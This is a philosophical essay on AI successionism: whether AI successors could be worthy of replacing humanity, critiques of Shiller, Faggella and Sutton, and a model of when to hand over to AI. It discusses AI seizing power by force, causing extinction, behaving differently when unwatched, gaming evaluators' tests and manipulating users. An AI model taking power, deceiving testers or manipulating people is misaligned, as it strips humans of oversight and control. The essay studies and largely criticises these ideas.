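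In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon's criticism of their proposal that robots could preserve humanity's value. They cite an experiment in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had chatbots play games that economists use to study trust, fairness and cooperation. GPT-4's choices were within the normal human range, and where they differed from the average person's, they tended to be more generous. This is some evidence that machines could act on human values. It doesn't show whether a robot would have the kind of value that a human being has, which their proposal also requires.

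To show that a successor had good values, we would need to know how it behaves when it has power and thinks nobody is watching. No test under human supervision can fully reproduce that situation. Its values might also change. In the speculative paper *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) expects a superintelligent AI's moral code to develop beyond what its makers gave it, perhaps dramatically, and thinks this may be desirable. Van Belle assumes no link between a being's intelligence, consciousness and moral behavior. Without such a link, we could not infer from a successor's intelligence whether its new values would be better than its old ones.

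### Descent that we could endorse

Requiring a successor to keep our values would be too strict, because it would make our mistakes permanent. People in 1700 mostly accepted slavery, and we are glad that their descendants did not. Mogensen suggests that people who care mainly about the values governing the future could judge a successor by how its values came to differ from ours. The change must be *ratifiable*, meaning that we could properly approve of each transition from us to the successor.

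He starts with our values because, although they are surely mistaken in various ways, working from them might still offer the best chance of a morally good future. Otherwise we leave the future to nature, which has no values, or to whatever species next dominates the planet, perhaps at our expense.

Mogensen only sketches the idea, and much depends on whose approval counts. Suppose a thousand small changes separate us from a distant successor. The people living through each change might approve of it, while we would be appalled by the final result. If we had to approve of the result as we are now, hardly any moral progress would pass the test, because people in 1700 would have rejected much of what we believe. If each generation only had to approve of the next step, almost anything might pass, given enough steps. A better standard is that people could approve of each step after hearing the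 reasons for it, without being manipulated. Abolishing slavery would pass, since people came to see that the arguments for slavery were bad, but a drug that made everyone content to obey would fail, even if everyone who took it was grateful afterwards.

This standard is hard to apply to designed minds, because a programmer can build in their approval. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating digital minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for humans. They think this could be a defensible compromise, and that the digital minds' own endorsement would count in its favour. But they also ask whether designing minds to consent is objectionable. Parents teach their children to respect them, yet we would be more uneasy about parents who altered their children's genes to ensure that respect. If engineered consent is suspect when it protects humans, it is equally suspect when a successor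 approves of replacing us because its makers designed it to.

The economist Robin Hanson wants us to have much less control over AIs. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says we should let our AI successors adapt to new conditions and decide for themselves what to be. We think parents should eventually give their children this freedom, and they can take a great deal for granted when they do, because children start out with human emotions and spend years among people before they leave home. It would be rash to give the same freedom to a mind about which we could take nothing for granted. Nor should we count on AIs favouring us for having made them. Van Belle has little confidence that they would, since caring for one's parents may just be a product of human biology and society.

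The total view doesn't require ratifiable descent. Someone who values humanity conservatively, in Cohen's sense, will want more than approval, because a change that everyone accepts can still destroy what she values. Ratifiability fits best with Knutzen's relay race, where it matters that someone continues what earlier runners began, even if the last runner doesn't resemble the first.

This condition is also the easiest to check. We might never find out whether a machine is conscious, but we could find out whether its developers told people what they were doing, whether anyone could refuse, and whether the machine came to power by persuasion or by force. Those facts could settle whether people were coerced or deceived, but we would still have to judge whether they would have approved with more time and better information.

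### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has popularised the idea that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. His podcast, The Trajectory, discusses which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future, and a London Futurists episode with him considers criteria for judging a superintelligent AI. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining a worthy successor as one that would exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value. Elsewhere he has singled out consciousness and autopoiesis.

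Capability and intelligence are the easiest of these to measure, at least roughly. We can give AI systems tasks that people find hard and see how many they complete, although developers must keep replacing the tests as the systems master them. Ability to survive is harder to measure because the relevant period is thousands or millions of years. We could test whether a system can repair itself and make its own spare parts, but we would learn whether it could outlast humanity only after handing over to it.

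Autopoiesis can be tested too, but if Schwitzgebel is right, a fairly ordinary AI system could pass a test for a minimal form of it. Faggella presumably means something richer, such as a capacity to keep developing and having new kinds of experience. We couldn't show that a system has new kinds of experience without showing that it has experiences at all, so we would still need a way to detect consciousness.

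We have no instrument for measuring moral value, and Faggella's other criteria are no substitute. A successor could be more intelligent and resilient than all of humanity combined and feel nothing. Even if it were conscious, comparing its moral value with that of eight billion people would require a theory of well-being. A mind with one overwhelming pleasure might have more value than humanity under hedonism, but almost none under a theory that lists goods such as friendship and knowledge. Faggella's criteria are useful as a list of things to find out, but they can't serve as a test for accepting a successor. The criteria we can test now are the least informative about whether the successor would be worth having, and a sufficiently capable system would know which answers the testers wanted.

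### The four successors

The conditions give each of the imaginary successors a different profile.

| Successor | Moral status | Good life | Good values, or ours | Descent we could endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious optimiser | Only if preferences are enough | Only if getting what it wants is enough | Has our goals, in its makers' wording | Yes, if people freely chose it |
| Happy mind with alien values | Yes | Yes, if pleasure is enough | No | Depends on how it arose |
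| Emulated human society | Yes, if computation can produce consciousness | Depends on how the emulations live | Yes, at least to begin with | Yes, if people agreed to the change |
| Conscious AI that seized power | Yes | Possibly | Some of ours, but apparently not respect for consent | No |

The optimiser maintains libraries that nobody will read and develops cures for people who no longer exist. Its makers gave it those goals because they cared about readers and patients, so it still follows their instructions but no longer serves their purpose. If it also spread through the galaxy, it could do harm by taking over planets where other creatures live or might have evolved, whereas an empty universe would at least leave room for them. Someone who thinks unconscious preferences matter can still count the optimiser's successes as good for it, but would have to say the same about the machines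 that want there to be fourteen stars.

The grass-counter is happy, and for a hedonist who accepts the total view, a universe full of such minds could be better than any human future. Most other people will feel that something has gone wrong, and those who think a good life also needs friendship, knowledge or achievement can explain why. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers would deny that satisfying a desire to count grass makes a life go better. The grass-counter's strangeness alone is not a good objection. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write warmly of love for whatever strange and alien minds we might build or meet. They would worry about whether the happiness could last. The grass-counter cares only about counting, so if it found that it could count faster without feeling anything, it would have no reason to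 keep its bliss.

Emulated humans come closest to satisfying everyone. They would begin with our memories, friendships and unfinished projects, and could continue Knutzen's relay race where we left off. Yet if Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, none of them might be conscious. Even if they were, their owners might run them for an afternoon's work and then delete them. And the people who agreed to be scanned might not have agreed to millions of copies or to later owners' edits.

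An AI that took power by force is the hardest successor to judge. Rome conquered Greece, then copied its statues, taught its philosophy and imitated its poets. The survival of Greek culture was good, but it didn't excuse the conquest. A conquering AI could also preserve and enjoy our culture for millions of years. On the total view, those years would count fully if the AI's life was good. Handfield, who thinks successors benefit us by continuing our culture, would also have some reason to be glad of them. Mogensen's standard rules this AI out, because nobody could ratify a change that someone forced on them.

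The violence is also evidence about the AI's values. Christiano wanted successors who, in our place, would have treated us well, and this one could have treated us well but didn't. It might treat other minds it met or made no better, which should lower our estimate of how well the future would go even if we count only welfare.

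## Arguments for and against replacing humanity with AI

Even if a machine had moral status, a good life and decent values, that alone wouldn't mean humanity should make way for it, just as a town can welcome newcomers without its residents having to leave. Successionists need a further argument for letting AI take our place. They mostly make their case in talks, interviews and social media posts, but the most careful version appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017.

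### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, considers a time when we can design artificial creatures whose lives would be much better than ours and which would use resources more efficiently. He argues that we should then engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. (Shiller is the philosopher whose team later built the statistical model of AI consciousness.)

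He suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the one before, until only the artificial creatures were left. He doesn't want any killing, coercion or suicide. He says that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but not that we would have a strict duty to do it. People's right to decide for themselves about having children might mean that they did nothing wrong by refusing.

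The argument has five main premises, and different critics have to deny different ones.

| Premise | Who would deny it |
|---|---|
| We will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally | Seth, if consciousness depends on being alive |
| We could leave out our weaknesses, so these minds would live much better lives than we do | People who expect neglect or commercial pressure to spoil those lives |
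| If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who exists | Defenders of the person-affecting view |
| Dying out gradually would cost us comparatively little | Anyone persuaded by Scheffler's infertility case |
| Nothing about humanity is valuable enough, and hard enough to replace, to outweigh the gain | Cohen, who valued particular things and not just their good qualities |

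Shiller calls the principle about future generations the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from the harder-to-reject principle that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off by making future generations much worse off. Suppose that if we burn a lot of coal, the people of the next century will have a welfare of 40, and if we don't, a different set of people will have a welfare of 60. Burning the coal isn't worse for any particular person, since the people at 40 would otherwise never have existed. If it is still wrong, the reason seems to be that the people who will exist have lower welfare than those who could have existed instead.

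Now suppose we are heading for a welfare level of 40 and could reach 60 by making a small sacrifice. The welfare levels and the two groups of people are the same as before. Shiller can't see why we must avoid the lower level in the first case but may settle for it in the second. He adds that almost every large policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so if we counted only the bad ones, we could hardly do anything.

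This is a good argument against people who object to burning the coal because of the welfare levels. Someone could instead object that each generation has a claim to a planet in no worse condition than the one the previous generation received. That would make burning the coal wrong without requiring us to improve on what we inherited, let alone to stop having children.

The argument doesn't need the total view. The choice is like Clare's, between a worse life and a better one, so Lenman could keep denying that extra lives improve the world and still be open to the argument. Shiller cites Lenman as having convincingly shown that an earlier end to humanity isn't bad in itself. But Lenman also thought that the last generation would lose a great deal, which challenges the premise that replacement would require little sacrifice. Shiller answers that the last humans would have one another and their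 artificial progeny for company. That might relieve loneliness, and Handfield would add that the progeny could carry on our culture, but it would do much less for a woman who wanted a child of her own.

One of three objections Shiller considers is that our flaws give our lives depth. He replies that we could build flaws into artificial creatures too, including mortality, gambling problems and a neurotic insecurity that ruins most of their romances. He also argues that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. He is right about that, but a designer who gave a creature a gambling problem for its own good would owe it a justification.

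Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. Shiller thinks starting from scratch will probably be easier, because our bodies are hard to repair and our emotional problems are even harder. Even perfected humans would still need food, land and space. The claim about ease is a guess about technology, but the claim about resources is hard to dispute if the alternative is digital minds that run on a little electricity.

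Finally, humans might add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designed creatures could vary far more than we do, and that we have been terrible for natural diversity. It may also be unfair to create people who will be worse off just to make the world more varied. He adds that if preserving the species has value, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

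That last concession weakens Shiller's argument more than Shiller acknowledges. Shulman and Bostrom suggested leaving humans 0.01% of all resources. Taking that share away as well would improve the future by about one part in ten thousand, and we would lose the entire species. Under the Future Beneficence Principle, we should act when the improvement is great and the sacrifice comparatively small, so the principle seems to support sharing resources with the machines on terms that heavily favour them, but not human extinction.

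Shiller's refusal to use force supports the same conclusion. Suppose 99% of people choose artificial children and 1% keep having human ones. About 80 million humans would remain once everyone else had died. If the machines left them room and their numbers grew by 1% a year, there would be 8 billion humans again in about 460 years. Humanity can therefore die out voluntarily only if practically everyone in every generation agrees to it.

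In a footnote, Shiller says he finds a stronger thesis about as plausible, namely that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong somewhere. Shiller allows that his argument may work as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, but he wants sceptics to say which one. He thinks it very reasonable to object that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind. But this objection doesn't address the moral question, and someone who relies on it might have to accept his conclusion if the science of consciousness improved.

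### Inevitable, permissible or required

Successionists may claim that AI will take over no matter what we do, that it would be permissible to let it, or that we ought to bring it about. These claims are easy to confuse. Shiller defends a mild version of the third. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, starts from the first, that an AI takeover is inevitable.

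In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will succeed us. He gave four reasons: humanity has no single government or shared view about how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

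Sutton's first and last reasons are the weakest. Countries have sometimes held back from using a technology without a world government to stop them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being since. But cloning offers far less money and power than AI, so this is only modest evidence that countries could hold back on AI. The last reason is weak because the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful. Sutton could reply that a much larger gap in intelligence would give AI power over us, as it gave us power over chimpanzees. But chimpanzees still exist, so this would show at most that we will lose control, not that we will die out.

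Even if succession were inevitable, it wouldn't follow that it was good or that anyone may hasten it. Everyone's death is inevitable, but that doesn't justify murder. Inevitability might give us a reason to prepare and to care about what sort of successor we get, but it can't support the claim that we ought to bring succession about, since succession would happen whether or not we acted.

Sutton also compares AIs to children, as Moravec did, to argue that succession is permissible. In a press interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

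This doesn't answer the question. The people the AIs killed would have a complaint because they wanted to live, whatever their DNA. Parents also don't give their children unlimited freedom. A mother whose grown son attacked her with an axe would try to stop him, and she could do so while still regarding him as her son.

### The charge of speciesism

Sutton's remark about DNA resembles an accusation that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made against Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Max Tegmark's recollection, relayed in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Page described digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital beings, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Because these accounts come from other people, we can only guess how Page would defend the accusation.

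The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for giving less weight to a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species. He compared this to racism and sexism. If a machine could suffer, ignoring its pain because it was made of silicon would be speciesist in this sense.

But giving a being's interests equal weight doesn't require letting it replace you. Under Singer's principle, we shouldn't discount a pig's suffering, but that doesn't imply that pigs should replace farmers. If humans and conscious machines count equally, humans' interests in staying alive and having children still matter. To justify replacement, a successionist must also claim that the machines' lives would be better and that the better lives should have the resources. Both claims are premises of Shiller's argument, and neither follows from the charge of speciesism.

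Futurism finds a contradiction in the successionist position, because it treats humans as an expendable stage but assumes that intelligent, conscious beings have an important place in the universe. These views don't quite contradict each other, since someone can value intelligence and consciousness without caring whether humans or AIs have them. The disagreement is over whether humans are replaceable in this way.

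### Williams and the human point of view

Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between speciesism and racism. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. He thought that when we say humans matter, we mean that they matter to us, and he saw no mistake in that.

Williams imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive, come to understand us well, and conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until we are gone. We could try to dispute their calculation, but Williams thought the only question left at this point would be "Which side are you on?"

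In terms of Shiller's argument, Williams can accept that the machines would be happier, but he denies that an impartial comparison between our lives and theirs should settle what we do. Samuel, a journalist who opposes succession, similarly writes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves.

Singer replied that people have long asked Williams's question in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, usually to make anyone who questions the justice of the cause look like a traitor. This is a fair warning about loyalty, but a soldier who decides his side is wrong can go home. In Williams's case, admitting that the other side is right means agreeing that there should be no more humans.

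A successionist can also accept Williams's question and side with the machines. Some people feel more at home with the machines they are building than with most of humanity, and if there is no cosmic point of view, Williams can't say that they are mistaken. He shows that a person can refuse to make way for AI without making an error, but not that agreeing to make way would be an error.

### Panickssery and the family

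In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery objects to replacing humanity out of loyalty, because she prefers her own kind just as she prefers her relatives to strangers. She wouldn't agree to sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans counted.

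Panickssery does accept very gradual change, if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. Humans evolved from apes (she says chimps) in roughly this way. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Both stories end with a superior species, but in the second the chimps have no descendants. Her condition resembles Mogensen's idea of ratifiable descent, but also requires a family line.

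She might even accept a faithful simulation in which uploaded humans evolved at great speed, provided that everyone in it lived a full life and didn't exist merely to produce the next generation. If human extinction were nearly certain, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. She objects to people who would choose a successor even when humanity could continue.

Panickssery's view conflicts with Shiller's premise about costs at least as much as with his principle about future generations. If most people care deeply about having human descendants, then ending the human line is a heavy loss to them. Shiller calls such attachments biases, like favouring one's own race or sex. But people who want grandchildren are hurt by not having them, even if their wish has no impartial justification, so that hurt still counts as a cost.

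One reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it, so an instinct isn't a justification. Panickssery can answer that family love, unlike that urge, survives reflection, since most people who think carefully about why they love their children don't decide to love them less.

The same reader thought that humans might come to love some artificial beings as much as their grandchildren, or more, but he would want to meet them first. This is easy to believe, since adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestors. But adoption gives less support to replacing humanity, because people adopt a particular child who needs a home and don't usually give up their existing children for a more lovable one.

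Another difficulty is that family feeling fades over time. A descendant ten generations from now will inherit, on average, about 0.1% of her DNA from you, and some people say they feel no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines. Panickssery's best response is that nobody needs to love such distant people directly. A parent can love her children and want them to be free to have children whom they will love, and so on. This gives people in every generation a reason not to end the line of descent, though, like other generation-centred reasons, it doesn't show that a longer line is better from an impartial point of view.

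### What Alexander would want a successor to keep

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is more open to AI replacing humanity. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, argue about politics and make art that we couldn't understand. Humans stay on Earth or perhaps die out because they preferred artificial partners to real ones. He also describes a future in which an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would accept a future close enough to the first, but he thinks the default outcome lies somewhere between the two.

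He lists what he hopes people like Page are thinking about:

- **Consciousness.** If only a few kinds of useful information-processing are conscious, the most competitive machines may not be. Losing consciousness forever would be a great loss, perhaps a total one.
- **Separate individuals.** Many copies of a model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a machine trained hard for one purpose might have no use for it.

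Alexander thus denies that the machines we are likely to get would be the ones Shiller describes. A successionist can accept this and say we should work harder to build the right ones, as Alexander also advises. The successionist might question the second item on the list, since on the total view one enormous happy mind could be worth as much as a nation of smaller ones. Alexander doesn't argue for that item at length, but friendship, love and conversation all need at least two people, and a future without them would lack much of what makes the optimistic story attractive.

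Some people hope to avoid choosing between humanity and AI by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that we will, because people haven't merged with swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. In chess, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but now the human adds nothing.

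Alexander would resist successors that came by force even if they had everything on the list. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would fight. The aliens may be conscious and more advanced than we are, but nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks basic rights to life, liberty and property override questions about who is superior.

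This is a stronger reply than Williams's to the charge of speciesism because it doesn't depend on loyalty, and an impartial stranger could recognise the same rights. But it doesn't answer Shiller, who rules out force, and it doesn't apply to the artificial lovers in Alexander's first story. If people stop having children because machines are better company, nobody has violated anyone's rights. Anyone who thinks this would be a terrible way for humanity to end needs one of the other arguments.

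### Torres and digital eugenics

Torres calls the hope of replacing humans with superior digital beings "digital eugenics". In a 2024 paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres traced several ideologies popular among AI developers to twentieth-century eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

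A historical link to eugenics is a poor objection on its own to replacing humanity with AI, since modern statistics also owes a good deal to eugenicists. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) argues that eugenics was so ordinary a part of early twentieth-century science that a connection with it doesn't by itself discredit an idea. The essay considers the religious link more important. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted it to become an orthodox religious belief, and the essay sees a similar secular religion among today's advocates of AI. That may describe some successionists well, but a belief can function as a religion for its followers and still be supported by good arguments.

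Torres's objection is more serious when it concerns successionists' actual proposals. Shiller openly builds on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child, of those they could have, who is likely to have the best life. Historical eugenicists also ranked lives and wanted people they ranked lower to have fewer descendants, and governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people on those grounds. Shiller would rightly reply that he forbids coercion. He might add that a woman who takes folic acid before she conceives is also trying to have a child with a better life, and that nobody considers this sinister.

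Still, the woman who takes folic acid isn't trying to prevent any kind of person from being born in the future, whereas Shiller concludes that there should be no more humans because other beings would make better use of the resources. Few people would call this conclusion decent if it were about any smaller group, even if every member were free to refuse. The best successionist answer is that humanity would be deciding about itself. This works only if humanity as a whole decides, rather than a few companies on its behalf.

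### Why succession is harder to reject than it looks

Some contributors to LessWrong, the forum where Panickssery's post appeared, think opponents of succession have no stable position, because either defence they might give seems to undermine their objection. If an opponent says what makes the future valuable, such as love, humour and curiosity, a machine might have more of it than we do. If she declines to say, and claims only that people may protect what is theirs without having to justify it, then AI developers and the AIs may also pursue their goals without justifying them.

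A comparison with forests illustrates the first half of this dilemma. Replacing a wood with plastic trees would be a loss, but a successionist may instead imagine a forest with redwoods that grow peaches and walnuts, walkways high in the branches, mushrooms that light the paths at night, wolves that never attack people, and no mosquitoes. Many people who love forests would be thrilled to have one like this, and the woods they love now often grew back after logging.

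The forest comparison shows that we can love a thing without having to keep it exactly as it is, but not that we should cut down every existing forest to make room for improved ones. Even the person who thought up the improved forest wouldn't want that. Conservative valuing explains why, since a person can say exactly what she likes about old forests, admit that a new one could have more of it, and still have a reason not to destroy the old ones.

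The other half of the dilemma is too hasty, because a right to pursue one's own goals isn't a right to do so regardless of the harm to others. I may build what I like on my land, but not a dam that floods the village. Opponents of succession can hold AI developers to the same rule, and the AIs too if they are persons. But the rule gives them no grounds to object when someone freely leaves her money to an AI because she finds it wiser and kinder than any child she might have had. If enough people chose AI heirs over children, humanity would dwindle without anyone breaking the rule.

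So the argument succeeds against people who reject every possible form of succession, but it is much weaker against people who reject only the kinds that someone imposes on them or that AI companies are likely to produce.

### Who holds these views

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI. When former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

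Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. Some other guests were transhumanists, who hope to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and let it direct their joint evolution. He expected only a select group to make the transition, which is close to what Torres objects to. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on because AIs had learned from human writing.

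That last argument asks very little of a successor. The unconscious machine that looks after libraries nobody will read would satisfy it.

Samuel also describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" and says it has no particular allegiance to biological life. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has put "e/acc" in his social media profile.

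Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. Her reporting shows that it has supporters in influential places, but not how many. People attend symposiums out of curiosity, and Tan may like fast technological progress without wanting humanity to end. Most of the guests spoke on condition of anonymity, which suggests they don't expect the public to agree.

Far more people in the industry may accept a weaker idea, that AI should make the important decisions while humans live on. Critics call this "handoverism". Late in 2026 Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes a denial from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". Zvi believes Amodei has consistently said this in public, but also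 thinks no AI company has a good plan for building superintelligence and keeping humans in charge, so the only workable alternative to a handover is not to build it.

Amodei says that democracies should govern AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. This objection applies even more strongly to replacing humanity with AI. Shiller argues about what "we" should do as a species, but the people now closest to making that choice are a few thousand employees of AI companies.

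### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Many of those employees know the arguments that their work could be catastrophic. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), thinks this helps explain why successionism appeals to them. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, and it is painful to believe you are helping build something that may destroy everyone you love. It is also sad to think that machines will outdo humans at everything humans are proud of. An idea that relieves these tensions tends to spread, whether or not it is true. According to successionism, the builders are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be wonderful even if humans aren't in it.

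Kulveit expects people to build the ideology of replacing humanity with AI from ideas that are already popular. People who despair of human cruelty and pollution find it easier to think that humanity deserves to die out. People who admire the civil rights movement worry about the word "speciesism" because they don't want to be on the wrong side of the next struggle. Others already believe that progress is unstoppable. Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread these ideas too, and that a chatbot that persuades its users it is conscious may get more of their time and protection.

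None of this refutes successionism. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether it is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. People can accept a true belief because it is comforting, and a patient who is relieved to hear that her tumour is benign may have been told the truth. One reader complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has similar concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI.

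The explanation does affect how much weight to give other people's opinions. If AI researchers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, some brilliant researchers' belief in it is little evidence for it. Shiller's argument is unaffected, because anyone can check its premises and he published it years before the current boom.

Kulveit offers some counter-arguments in an appendix. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms we are likely to get are good. He also points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. And he thinks it is too early to decide, because humans could still become much wiser, individually and together, and might then choose differently.

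A successionist could answer that people may come to prefer AI successors without being tricked. Kulveit would reply that chatbots already talk some users into emotional dependence and into campaigning for AI rights, and that later systems will be better at it. If so, a widespread preference for AI successors might show only that AIs had become persuasive. People would need some way to tell whether they had changed their minds for good reasons, and the AIs they were considering as successors would be very poor advisers on that question.

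## Comparing an AI successor with a continued human future

People may have to choose between an AI successor and a continued human future before anyone can tell which is better. The comparison is hard because nobody knows what the AI would be like and because people disagree about why human extinction matters.

### Extinction by superintelligence

Torres asks how equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views would judge a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that caused human extinction. It might kill everyone with drones and engineered pathogens, or instantly and painlessly. It might also persuade everyone of Benatar's view that being born is a harm, so that people stop having children and the species dies out over about 120 years.

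The first possibility is that the AI is a valuable successor, with moral status and a good life. Torres considers this case only for further-loss views. If the AI counts as our descendant, humanity has not gone extinct on the broader definitions. Torres thinks we might still call the killing a horrible catastrophe, but one more like genocide than the murder of everyone. How much of the further loss remains depends on what that loss consists of. The AI could replace the happy lives that matter on the total view, but perhaps not the singing, family celebrations and jokes that Scheffler would miss.

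An equivalence theorist would presumably say that the successor makes no difference to how bad our extinction was, because eight billion murders are just as bad whoever lives on afterwards. Pro-extinctionists would be divided. Benatar should be disappointed by a successor that can suffer, because it would replace one population of sufferers with another. An environmentalist would gain little from an AI that covered the planet in power stations.

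If the AI feels nothing and has no moral value, each view judges the extinction as it would any other. Further-loss theorists would regret even the peaceful version, most pro-extinctionists would welcome it, and equivalence theorists would not mind it. Equivalence theorists could disagree about the instant, painless version, because on their view it is bad only if death can harm the person who dies, which Epicurus denied. Benatar would consider an unfeeling machine a better successor than one that can feel.

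People who agree that an AI must not kill us can still disagree about whether it would be better for the AI to be conscious. A believer in the total view hopes that it is conscious and happy, while Benatar should hope that it isn't conscious.

### A model of handing over

Suppose we can hand the world to an AI now, or wait until we have found out whether it is worth having. A human future is worth 1 and lasts with probability $h$. The AI is worth $s$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. If we wait and humanity survives, we hand over only if the AI proves valuable, and otherwise keep the human future. (This assumes that $s$ is more than 1, since there would be no reason to hand over to something worth less than we are.) The expected values are

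$$\text{hand over now} = ps, \qquad \text{wait} = h\,(ps + 1 - p)$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $h = 0.8$, the better choice depends on $s$:

| Value of a good successor ($s$) | Hand over now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 30 | 24.56 |

The advantage of waiting is that we don't give up the human future for something worthless. There is a 70% chance that the AI is worthless and an 80% chance that the human future lasts, so this advantage is worth 0.56. The disadvantage is that in 20% of cases humanity ends before it can hand over, and we lose the 30% chance of a successor worth $s$. That expected loss is $0.06s$, which equals the advantage when $s$ is about 9.3. Above that, handing over now has the higher expected value in the model, even though the AI is probably worthless.

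Shiller's argument for stepping aside in effect sets $p$ close to 1. If we already knew that the successor was valuable, we would learn nothing by waiting and would only add risk.

The model probably understates the value of waiting, because it uses $h$ both for the chance that humanity lasts and for the chance that humanity survives long enough to examine the AI. If the examination takes fifty years and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving that long, waiting is worth $0.98ps + 0.56$. With $s = 10$, waiting is worth 3.5 and handing over now is worth 3.0. Handing over now is better only if $s$ is above about 93.

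The value of waiting also depends on what might end humanity in the meantime. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave no successor. But if an AI of the same kind takes over by force, there is still a successor, with the same 30% chance of being valuable. If AI takeover were the only danger, waiting would be worth $ps + h(1-p)$, which is always more than $ps$, the value of handing over now. So in this model the risk of an AI takeover is no reason to hurry a handover, though the risk of a nuclear war or pandemic might be.

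Handing over looks worse if a failed successor could be harmful. Suppose a bad AI is worth −1 because it creates suffering. With $s = 10$, the value of handing over now falls from 3.0 to 2.3, below the 2.96 for waiting. Even a value of −0.06 for the bad AI would make waiting better than handing over now.

Unreliable tests make waiting less attractive. If our tests pass 90% of valuable AIs but also 20% of worthless ones, waiting is worth about 0.90 when $s$ is 2 and 2.63 when $s$ is 10, and handing over now becomes better than waiting once $s$ passes about 5.6. There is no accepted test for consciousness, so the real error rates may be higher. If the tests were uninformative, we would have to rely on the evidence we have now. With $s = 2$, we should keep the human future, which is worth 0.8, against 0.6 for the AI. With $s = 10$, we should hand over now, because waiting for a useless test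 would only delay the handover.

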